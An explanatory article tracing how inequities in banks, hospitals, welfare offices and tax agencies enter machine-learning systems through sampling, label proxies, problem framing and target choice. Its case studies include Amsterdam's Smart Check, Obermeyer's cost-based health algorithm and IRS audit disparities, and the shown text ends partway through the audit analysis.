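# How inequities from social institutions enter AI systems through data, problem framing and deployment

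## Institutional inequality and the stages of an AI project

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use machine learning to help decide who gets a loan, an appointment, a job interview or a visit from an inspector. The software finds patterns in past cases, usually from the organisation's own files, and applies them to new ones. If the organisation has treated some groups worse than others, its files contain traces of that treatment, and a system that learns from them can repeat it even if nobody entered race or sex as a variable and the software works as designed. Inequality can also enter through the choice of what to predict or through how staff use a prediction. Anyone who wants to judge or repair such a system needs to know where the inequality entered, how much that route contributes to the decisions people face, and what someone could change at that point.

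### Institutional inequality and individual prejudice

Institutional inequality is a lasting difference in how an organisation or a system of rules treats groups, whether or not anyone in it intends this. Much of the vocabulary comes from American writing on race. Stokely Carmichael introduced the term "institutionalized racism" in the 1960s. *Restitution Through Equity-Focused Mentoring* quotes his example from Birmingham, Alabama, in which he called the bombing of a Black church individual racism and the deaths of five hundred Black babies a year from lack of food, shelter and medical facilities institutional racism.

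In public health, Jones (2000) defined institutionalized racism as unequal access, by race, to the goods, services and opportunities of a society. Custom, practice and law maintain this inequality, so there may be no identifiable perpetrator. Jones illustrated this with a gardener who has two flower boxes, one of rich soil and one of poor. The flowers in the poor soil grow badly and drop their seed into the same soil, where the next generation also grows badly. After ten years the gardener concludes that the flowers in the rich soil were the better kind. A statistical model fitted to ten years of flower heights, without data on soil, would support the same conclusion.

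The idea extends beyond race. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) use "systemic bias" to mean institutional procedures that favour some social groups and disadvantage others. They note that it can arise when a majority simply follows existing rules.

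Hospitals in the American South are a clear historical example of institutional inequality. The Hill-Burton Act of 1946 allowed separate facilities for Black and white patients if the services were of similar quality. *Can federal policy help overcome systemically reinforced racial inequities* reports that the authorities did not actively enforce that condition and that Southern states spent more per head on care for white residents. The rule was openly racial, but an admissions clerk could apply it without ill will and still produce the same effect. Sanford (2023) recounts how the rule ended in *Conditions of Participation*. A federal appeals court ruled the "separate but equal" provision unconstitutional in 1963, and the government then made desegregation a condition of payment under Medicare, the new federal insurance for the elderly. Fewer than half of Southern hospitals had agreed a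 month before Medicare's launch in July 1966, but officials counted over 70 percent as compliant by launch day.

Researchers disagree about how much hospital desegregation improved health. *Civil Rights, the War on Poverty, and Black-White Convergence in Infant Mortality* estimates that desegregation saved 5,000 to 7,000 Black infants. Anderson, Charles and Rees (2020), in *The Federal Effort to Desegregate Southern Hospitals*, compared counties by the date their hospitals qualified for Medicare and found no effect on the Black-white gap in infant mortality. Unequal treatment by an institution is often much easier to document than the size of its consequences, and the same difficulty arises with AI systems.

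A rule that never mentions race can have a similar effect. Until 1965, the Duke Power Company kept its Black workers at a North Carolina plant in the lowest-paid department. When it dropped that policy, it required a high school diploma for transfer to other departments, and later accepted passing scores on two aptitude tests instead. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. White employees hired before the requirement continued to do the better jobs satisfactorily. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer may not use a requirement that shuts out Black workers and has no demonstrated relation to job performance, even if the employer's intentions are good. Lawyers call a neutral rule's unequal effect on a protected group disparate impact, and some laws restrict it without proof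 of intent. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of the protected trait.

Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, showed how economists can measure this distinction. They asked hiring managers to rate résumés for entry-level jobs. Some résumés had distinctively white names and some distinctively Black names, with work experience drawn from the same distribution. Another set had Black names and the work history that would result from discrimination in earlier applications, at rates measured in a previous field study. Changing only the name made a small and statistically insignificant difference. Changing both the name and the work history lowered the ratings by about a fifth of a standard deviation, even though the researchers had told the managers where the gap in experience came from. Deleting the names would therefore have removed very little of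 the disparity. "Blind" algorithms can leave disparities in place for the same reason, because they omit the protected trait but keep everything that correlates with it.

### A loan system from beginning to end

The life cycle of an AI project consists of the stages from choosing the problem to monitoring the system in use. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) follows an imaginary loan-approval system through most of these stages, starting with data collection. Schwartz and colleagues put a "pre-design" stage before data collection, in which somebody decides what the problem is and whether AI can help with it.

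Problem framing is the decision about which social question a model will answer, about whom, and for what action. A bank losing money on unpaid loans, for example, could use a model to find applicants who are likely to default and refuse them, or to find existing borrowers who are heading for trouble and offer them easier terms. The two models would use much the same records, but a high score would lead to refusal in one case and easier terms in the other.

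The bank chooses refusals. It wants to know creditworthiness, which researchers call a construct because nobody can observe it directly. The bank therefore needs a proxy, a quantity that it does record, such as whether a past borrower fell ninety days behind on payments. This proxy becomes the target variable, which the model learns to predict, and its recorded value for one borrower is that borrower's label.

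Next the team chooses whose data to collect. It might use state residents, credit card holders or previous applicants, and each choice leaves out some people who may later apply. For each person, the team collects features such as income, occupation, debts and number of cards, estimates missing entries, and merges detailed job titles into broad groups. In Suresh and Guttag's example, the team uses 600 of 1,000 records to train the model, 100 to choose between versions of it, and 300 for the final test.

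These records also reflect the lender's own past conduct. Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour (2026), in *Bias in AI systems*, cite research on the US mortgage market in which Black and Latino borrowers paid 5.4 to 7.7 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more than white borrowers of comparable credit risk, or roughly $160 to $230 a year on a balance of $300,000. This modest extra cost makes repayment slightly harder, and the label records whether borrowers repay.

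Training then adjusts the model to bring its predictions as close as possible to the labels. The team tests the model on the records they held back and picks a cut-off that turns a continuous score into "low risk" or "high risk". Once the model is in use, a loan officer sees the result and may be able to override it. Applicants may or may not be able to appeal. The loans the bank grants become records for the next version of the model.

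### What the evaluation measures

Invented figures can illustrate the terms that evaluators use. Two groups apply to the bank, and the outcome is whether an applicant defaults.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who default | 100 | 200 |
| Scored high risk | 200, of whom 60 default | 600, of whom 180 default |
| Scored low risk | 800, of whom 40 default | 400, of whom 20 default |
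| Reliable payers scored high risk | 140 of 900 | 420 of 800 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome: 10 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B. Calibration means that a given score corresponds to the same observed risk in every group, and this model has it, since 30 percent of high-risk applicants and 5 percent of low-risk applicants default in both. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags anyway. Here it is about 16 percent in group A and 53 percent in group B. (Suresh and Guttag count approval as the positive result in their loan example, so there a false positive is a loan to someone who does not repay.)

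If the bank refuses everyone it scores as high risk, it approves 80 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B. US employment guidelines generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact, and here the ratio is one half. The law on lending is unsettled. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its main fair-lending regulation, effective 21 July 2026. According to a law firm's briefing, it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's reading of the statute (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). Two organisations sued over the change in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

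A reliable payer in group B is therefore more than three times as likely to be refused as one in group A, even though the score is equally accurate about risk in both groups. Whether that is an injustice, and what kind, depends on why group B defaults more often and on whether the recorded defaults reflect creditworthiness equally well in both groups. The table cannot settle either point, because every figure in it is based on those recorded defaults.

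### A notation for the thing and its record

Suresh and Guttag keep the true quantities and the recorded ones apart by giving them different symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the loan system |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y | true features and true outcome | an applicant's real circumstances; creditworthiness |
| s | sampling function, from the target population to the people in the data | this bank's past borrowers |
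| r | measurement function from X to the recorded features X′ | what reaches the credit file |
| t | measurement function from Y to the recorded label Y′ | ninety days behind, or not |
| f | the function that the model learns | the risk score |
| k | the function that computes the evaluation results | error rates on the 300 test records |
| h | the function that turns a prediction, with other information, into a decision | the cut-off and the loan officer |

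Ideally, a model would predict the outcome of interest from the relevant characteristics, and would hold for the whole target population. In practice, a team trains the model on recorded proxies for those characteristics and that outcome, using only a sample of people. An ordinary test will not reveal the difference, because it uses the same proxies. A model can therefore be perfectly calibrated to the recorded label and still be wrong about the construct that the label is meant to measure, with larger errors for one group than for another.

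### Why more data repairs one model and not the other

Suresh and Guttag open with two hypothetical projects. In the first, a medical researcher trains a model on hospital records to detect heart attacks, and it misses more of them in women than in men. She suspects that the records include too few women who had heart attacks, so she adds more and retrains the model, which then performs better for women. In the second, a co-worker who is hiring laboratory technicians trains a model on résumés and human ratings of the candidates. It rates women as suitable far less often than men. He also adds many more women to the data, but the model still favors men.

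In this notation, the heart-attack model has a fault in s. The example assumes that the labels are accurate, but the sample contains too few women for f to learn the signs of a heart attack in women. Adding more women's cases corrects this. The hiring model has a fault in t. Y is the ability to do the job and Y′ is a rater's opinion of that ability, and raters score women lower than men of the same ability. Adding more records doesn't correct this, because they pass through the same t.

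Suppose 60 percent of the men and 60 percent of the women who apply could do the job well. Raters mark 90 percent of the able men as suitable but only 70 percent of the able women, and they reject everyone else. The label "suitable" then goes to 54 percent of men and 42 percent of women. The standard error of the estimated rate for women is about 5 percentage points with 100 women in the data and about half a point with 10,000. The larger sample gives the model a more precise estimate of 42 percent, but the true figure is 60. Ahmad and colleagues define label bias for a group as the average difference between the probability of the true outcome and the probability of the recorded one. Here it is 6 points for men and 18 for women, regardless of sample size.

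*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), an earlier version of the framework, makes the same point in general form. Training looks for the function f that minimises the average of J(f(x), y) over the training data, where J measures the error of a single prediction and y is always a recorded label.

The hiring model needs a different way of measuring its target. The employer could use marks on a practical test, with names hidden from the marker, or records of how people performed once hired. These are also proxies, and a supervisor's appraisal may be biased in the same way as the original ratings. Suresh and Guttag recommend measurement that takes account of context, and cite a project on Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago. The researchers hired experts from the community to label the posts, who recognised song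 lyrics that might elsewhere be read as threats.

Collecting more data might not repair the heart-attack model, because its labels are diagnoses, which can be wrong. In the 2019 version, the repairable project was a smile detector, whose labels anyone can check against the photographs. Suresh and Guttag observe that discrimination can lead to more missed or mistaken diagnoses in some groups, and that diagnoses involving pain differ by sex and race. If doctors at this hospital overlooked heart attacks in women, the records would list those women as healthy, and adding more such records would train the model to miss them too. More data is a remedy only where r and t are already acceptable, and somebody has to check that separately.

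Inequality can also lie in X and Y themselves, when accurate records describe unequal conditions. More data of the same kind will not help there either, though Suresh and Guttag allow that a team might deliberately over-sample some cases so that the training data no longer mirrors the world. Whether the team should do so is partly a moral question. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a dependence on a sensitive characteristic that in principle should not exist, so two people can agree on every number and still disagree about whether there is any bias to correct. Repairing the data or the model does not fix problems at h either. Of the seven sources of harm that Suresh and Guttag list, they consider the one at h hard to deal with because complex institutions and human decision-makers usually determine h.

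We can use these symbols only after someone has chosen Y and decided what the decision will do to people. The bank that set out to refuse likely defaulters could sample everybody, measure them without error and train an excellent model, and still not know which of the applicants it refused would have kept up their payments on easier terms.

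## Which social problems are turned into prediction tasks

Problem framing includes the choice of whether to predict at all. To reduce missed hearings, for example, a court can predict which defendants will fail to appear and keep them in jail until trial, or it can remind every defendant of the date, which requires no prediction. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which a simple reminder reduced missed appearances.

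The usual fairness tests start after someone has decided to turn a social problem into a prediction task. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants, and found that its false positive rate for Black defendants was nearly twice that for white defendants. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks readers to imagine that the journalists had found no disparity. People would still disagree about whether the state may lock someone up for a crime that person has not committed, and no comparison between groups could settle that disagreement.

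### Questions that an institution can easily ask

An organisation can easily turn a question into a prediction task if it has past cases with recorded outcomes, has the power to act on a score, and gains financially from acting. A welfare office meets all three conditions when it looks for incorrect claims. In Amsterdam, officials can request an applicant's bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the home unannounced, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Each investigation produces a recorded conclusion that can serve as a label, and each refused benefit saves money.

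Some people are entitled to benefits but never apply. They leave no applications for a model to learn from, enforcement powers are little use in finding them, and helping them claim would raise spending. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to look for them. Amsterdam's Algorithm Register does list a tool that works in residents' favour. The *Discharge advice tool*, in use since July 2025, identifies which requests for municipal tax relief qualify. But it only works on requests residents have already made, so it does not help those who never apply.

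Existing records also influence how an agency understands a problem. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* summarises a study by Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi of Peru's system for assessing household poverty and deciding who is eligible for support. They argue that AI can change how a government defines a social problem, as well as how quickly it delivers a service. Once eligibility depends on administrative data, hardship that is not recorded in the data has no effect on the decision.

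Private institutions have the same incentives. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe American universities that predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. A university can take a $20,000 scholarship, enough to cover a poor student's full tuition, and split it among four wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Each pays the remaining $15,000 a year, so together they bring in $240,000 over four years. The university could instead look for the most diverse class that would reach a given graduation rate.

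### How a sales goal became a credit score of 500

Few outsiders see how a company decides what to predict. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* draws on six months in 2017 when one of its two authors worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company and interviewed staff. The paper follows a project at a subsidiary it calls CarCorp, which sold car dealers the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor or short credit histories. CarCorp's project manager wanted to "improve the quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

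Staff disagreed about what quality meant. Some thought it depended on a person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They decided it meant whether the dealer could finance the purchase. Dealers had different approval rules, so the task became to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve them. That required records of dealers' past decisions, but few dealers shared them.

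The team turned to credit scores, which matter a great deal for approval. CarCorp could not legally obtain exact scores without consent, but it had approximate ranges for about a tenth of its leads and hoped to predict the rest. The ranges came from several suppliers and overlapped. Business analysts then said that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the team simplified the task to predicting whether a person's score was above or below 500. Too many people had a recorded range of 476 to 525, which includes 500, and the model did barely better than random guessing. Free tax data by postal area did not help, and the team decided against buying better data. The company halted the project two months later.

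Each substitution changed who stood to gain. Under the matching plan, almost everyone would have reached some dealer, but the model would have learned the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudice. Under the 500 cut-off, people below the line might never have reached a dealer, but dealers might have considered some people above it they used to pass over. Passi and Barocas do not say which is fairer, because the answer depends on whether one cares more about each person's chance of a loan or about correcting dealers' habits.

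The staff could have considered fairness when they defined quality, when they gave up on collecting dealers' decisions, or when they chose the cut-off. They did not discuss it at any of these points, and their choices depended far more on the available data and the cost of getting more. None of the definitions in the study reflected the borrower's interests, such as whether the loan was affordable. CarCorp never used the model, so the case cannot show harm to borrowers, but the researchers saw staff redefine problems in similar ways in the company's other projects.

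### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues object to a whole category of such projects, which they call "predictive optimization", and list seven flaws that recur in it. These systems use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. The definition excludes models that copy admissions officers' past decisions and models that send police patrols to particular areas.

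| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student who will leave because of a move to another city gains little from help aimed at struggling students |
| The target differs from the construct | Courts care about new crimes, but the tools predict new arrests |
| The training data do not match the place of use | Some courts use a tool trained on data with over ten times their own rate of violent reoffending |
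| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A model with two features did about as well as COMPAS, which had 137 |
| Errors fall unequally on groups | If base rates differ, a calibrated score cannot have equal false positive rates |
| Proper appeals are expensive | Dutch authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud, and many had no way to correct the data |
| People adapt to the measure | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have rewarded patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age |

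To test the list of seven flaws, they searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and chose eight consequential ones. These included COMPAS, the hiring platform HireVue, the online lender Upstart and a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system. This supports the list less strongly than it may seem, because they drew the flaws from past controversies, so famous cases were likely to fit, and because "partial" evidence could mean research on a similar product or their own reasoning. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, they had only partial evidence of all seven flaws.

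The first flaw matters most for problem framing. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued that many policy problems need only a prediction, just as someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only to know if it will rain. Their main example was hip and knee replacement, which is of little use to a patient who dies within the year. They estimated that moving operations away from the riskiest 10 percent of patients would avert 10,512 futile ones, but would also postpone surgery for 38,533 patients who would have survived the year. Wang and colleagues reply that the model predicts death but does not measure how much each patient would gain from a new joint or what risk each would accept. Other eligible people would receive the operations, so the 38,533 postponements are not a net loss of surgeries, but nobody can tell from mortality alone whether the exchange does more good than harm.

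Judges, recruiters and caseworkers also misjudge people, treat groups unequally and give poor reasons. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is noisy, costly and biased, and that fixed rules can be crude. They argue that because vendors sell predictive systems as accurate, fair and efficient, developers should have to show that a system avoids the seven flaws before anyone uses it. This does not show that an agency would decide better without the model, because they did not put human decision-makers through the same case-by-case test. In the research they cite on COMPAS, people with little or no criminal justice expertise predicted about as well as the tool.

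Wang and colleagues have since narrowed their claim. They called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate" in the abstract of their 2023 draft, but write in the 2024 journal version that it fails on its own terms. All four also co-wrote *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which treats a deployed system as a change of policy and calls on researchers to study its effects on people as well as its predictions. On that view, the fair comparison is between whole ways of running a service, with or without a model. The alternatives to a model include a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, and simple public categories such as the age groups and occupations that US states used to ration the first COVID-19 vaccines.

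### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a predictive system to decide which welfare applications needed investigation, and the city tried unusually hard to make it fair. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. More than half of the city's investigations found nothing wrong. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find real problems more often. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 people spared debt collection.

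The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. A score above 0.56 sent the application to an investigator. The label was "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted its staff interpreted subjectively. Smart Check is a borderline case of predictive optimization because it predicted what an investigator would conclude about an application already submitted.

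Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the original model, which staff first ran on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
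| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city had checked its caseworkers for bias, which few agencies do, and found the opposite pattern: they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

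Officials chose the second row of the table as their test of fairness because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure equals the false positive rate (the third row) multiplied by the share of the group that needs no investigation. The figures imply that this share was 53 percent for Dutch applicants and 40 percent for the others. If the city had brought both groups to 15 percent on its measure, an applicant who needed no investigation would still have had a 28 percent chance of being wrongly flagged if Dutch and 37 percent if not. On the fourth row, Dutch applicants already fared worse under the original model. No setting could have equalised every row while the groups' recorded rates of needing investigation differed.

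To correct the bias, the team reweighted the training data. Among cases labeled worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, they did the opposite. This weakened the link between nationality and the label, and in a new test the two groups had almost the same share of wrongful flags. But the team corrected only for nationality. The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap grew, as did the gap in the fourth row. In internal tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than the caseworkers.

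The city then tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. It also sent more people to investigators than before, but the investigators were barely more likely to find a real problem. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to the training data, in which over half the cases merited investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of people. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but the cut-off does not explain why the bias changed direction.

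The city's own account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias test was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports says that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two methods, which weakens the claim of improvement.

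The bias test may have been inconclusive because the pilot was small. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 200 people in all, chance alone could easily produce a 22 percent gap between men and women. The evidence that the model discriminated is therefore weaker than the reversal suggests, but the city's own condition required evidence that the model did not discriminate.

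In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, had asked the city to stop. Its members objected to the use of age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control. They also thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. They saw other problems as more urgent, including benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and the duty to document every change in a person's circumstances. The city removed age and some other variables but continued.

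In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The project team had wanted another year of testing. The city estimated that the work had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Caseworkers went back to screening the applications, although the city's analysis had found that they were biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this a decision in its own right, and the consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. This is a fair complaint when comparing two ways of screening applicants, but the pilot was too short to settle it. It also doesn't address the objection of the Participation Council, which opposed the model's purpose and regarded the existing system as discriminatory too. Fewer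 wrongful investigations would have benefited claimants. But if the aim was to keep people out of debt, the city could also have spent the money on staff to contact them and help with their applications, an option one council member raised afterwards.

### Turning the prediction on judges

Researchers can also keep the method and change whose behaviour it predicts. *Studying Up* (Barabas, Doyle and colleagues, 2020) takes its title from a debate in anthropology that goes back to 1972, when Laura Nader urged her colleagues to study powerful people as well as poor ones. The paper applies this idea to pretrial risk assessment. More than half a million people in the United States are in jail without a conviction or sentence, Quartz reports, and pretrial detainees account for 99 percent of the growth in jail populations since 2002. The Prison Policy Initiative, a research group, attributes much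 of this to money bail.

Pretrial risk tools usually score a defendant's risk of "failure to appear" (FTA) in court, and a judge acts on the score. Barabas and colleagues built a model that scores a judge's risk of "failure to adhere" (also FTA) to the US Constitution by imposing unaffordable bail without due process of law. In this model, unlawful detention is the harm and the judge is the source of the risk, whereas detention is usually a response to a risk that the defendant poses. The researchers wanted people in authority to see what it is like to have a statistical score sum up their likely conduct, and did not intend courts to use the model.

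The reversal does not remove the technical problems. Court files rarely state what a defendant could afford, so a model would need a proxy, such as whether the person stayed in jail after the judge set bail. A judge with a high score could object, as a defendant might, that other people's conduct is a poor basis for judging an individual. And anyone who wants to hold judges to account can review their past bail orders without predicting the next one. But these objections also apply to the defendant scores that courts use to decide who goes free. In *Beyond Bias*, Barabas (2021) moves from this experiment to fairness research, which she criticises for correcting narrow forms of bias while leaving punitive practices unquestioned.

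### Whether affected people change the question

If institutions choose questions that suit them, one remedy is to involve the people the system will assess. In Amsterdam, involving them changed the model's inputs but not its purpose. The city first presented its plan to the Participation Council in late 2021, about two years after design work began, and the council could only advise. The city abolished the council in 2024. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025), clients or their organisations hold at least six of up to twelve seats on another advisory council for the same area of welfare law.

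A project in Los Angeles involved community partners earlier. The region has far fewer homes for homeless people than it needs, so staff use a questionnaire and a risk score to decide who gets priority. This tool identifies people at risk of jail, hospitalization, a psychiatric hold or death. Researchers and community partners revised it from March 2020 to May 2023. *AI-Augmented Prevention Science Needs Community-Engaged Prevention Science* (Rice and Young, 2025) reports that the partners helped define the problem, identify risk factors and pilot the tool, and that the researchers twice returned to an earlier stage because of the partners' input.

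Racial bias in the scores became a central concern of the revision, along with predicting who was in most danger. Rice and Young credit their partners with making the results more equitable and inclusive, though they are judging their own project. They cite a review of about 10,880 articles on AI in healthcare, of which only 21 described any community involvement.

Participation went further here than in Amsterdam, partly because the tool could help the homeless people it scored get a home, while welfare applicants could mainly hope to avoid an investigation. The partners could influence which harms counted and how staff asked about them. But they were still working on a tool for ranking people, and a better ranking moves some people up the list without increasing the number of homes.

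## How the choice of target variable builds in unequal treatment

An organisation that ranks people has to choose what the ranking will predict, and several target variables may suit the same goal. A hospital that wants to give extra care to its sickest patients could predict next year's medical bills, next year's emergency visits, or the number of chronic illnesses that will need treatment. These three tend to rise together, so a model that predicts one of them well usually predicts the others fairly well. But models built for different targets can put different people in the top few percent, and only those people get the extra care. If an institution's past treatment of a group has affected one target more than another, the choice of target determines how much of that treatment the model repeats. Researchers with unusual access to internal records have measured this effect in American health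 care and tax enforcement.

### Medical spending as a measure of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments with their doctors. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who gets them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these tools.

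The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

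The score was meant to find people with complex health needs, and it used cost as a proxy for need. The researchers could check the score against both medical records and insurance claims.

| Patients with the same risk score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, in the top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
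| Active chronic illnesses, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs, but the Black patients were more severely ill, with higher blood pressure, worse kidney function and less well-controlled diabetes. Judging by earlier clinical research, the difference in blood sugar alone corresponds to a 30 percent difference in the risk of death.

An invented example shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose white patients cost $3,000 a year for each chronic illness, and Black patients cost $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses. A white patient with four illnesses then costs $12,000, while Black patients who cost $12,000 have 4.6 illnesses on average. A model that predicts cost perfectly will give them all the same score, although the Black patients are sicker. The $1,800 gap is realistic, since Obermeyer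 and colleagues found a gap of $1,801 a year between Black and white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

Comparing average costs or scores would have missed the problem, because Black patients cost more than white patients overall ($8,442 a year against $7,540) and had slightly higher scores. But they were also considerably sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses against 1.2, and their costs were not proportionately higher.

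Every patient in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the lower spending. Poorer patients may still struggle to reach a clinic, take time off work or find child care. The relationship between doctor and patient also matters. In one trial that assigned Black patients to doctors at random, those who saw a Black doctor accepted more preventive care. Other research has found that Black patients trust the health system less, and that some doctors misjudge how much pain Black patients can tolerate. Spending in the study fits these explanations, since Black patients generated lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. The study did not measure how much each cause contributed.

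To estimate how many places were at stake, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified for extra help rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which are not known in advance.

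The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, identical except for the target variable. When the target was total cost, Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk 3 percent. When it was the number of active chronic illnesses, they made up 26.7 percent. When it was avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays, their share fell in between. Switching the target from total cost to chronic illnesses nearly doubled the Black share, but left it well below the 46.5 percent in the simulation. The switch also made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. The highest-risk 3 percent accounted for 16.5 percent of all costs under the cost model and 12.1 percent under the illness model.

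These figures come from one algorithm at one hospital, and the gap may be larger or smaller elsewhere. Cost was a common target, however. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms of this type, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. A count of chronic illnesses is also only a proxy, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

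### Which tax errors an agency looks for

Medical spending was a poor measure of what the hospital wanted to know. A tax agency can face a different problem when it chooses between two targets that both record real violations, because different people commit each kind.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about one in 200 individual tax returns. It also administers the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supplements the pay of low- and middle-income workers and is now the country's largest cash-based safety-net programme. The credit is refundable, so if it exceeds the tax a person owes, the IRS pays them the difference. In 2014 the maximum credit was $6,143, for a family with three or more children.

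Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million returns for 2014 and some 780,000 audits of them. They also used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen returns from 2010 to 2014, in which examiners checked almost every line. In ordinary audits, the agency learns the truth only about the returns it decides to examine, a problem known as selective labels. With the random audits, the researchers could estimate what audits would have found if returns had been chosen in other ways.

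The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses. For each taxpayer they calculated

P(Black | first name, surname, area) ∝ P(first name | Black) × P(surname | Black) × P(area | Black) × P(Black)

and divided by the same product summed over Black and non-Black, so that the two probabilities add up to one. The formula assumes that first name, surname and area are unrelated to one another within each racial group, which is probably false. The researchers therefore checked the results against about 2.5 million North Carolina taxpayers whose race they could find in voter records.

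They then estimated the audit gap in two ways. Let A be 1 if the IRS audits a return, B be 1 if the taxpayer is Black, b be the estimated probability that B is 1, and D be the true difference in audit rates. The first estimate, Dₚ, averages A over all taxpayers, using b as the weight for the Black rate and 1 − b for the non-Black rate. The second, Dₗ, is the slope of a regression of A on b. In a large sample:

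Dₚ = D − E[Cov(A, B | b)] / Var(B)

Dₗ = D + E[Cov(A, b | B)] / Var(b)

The first covariance is positive if Black taxpayers face more audits than non-Black taxpayers with the same estimated probability. The second is positive if, within each racial group, people with a higher estimated probability face more audits. Both were positive in the North Carolina records, so the true gap lies above Dₚ and below Dₗ.

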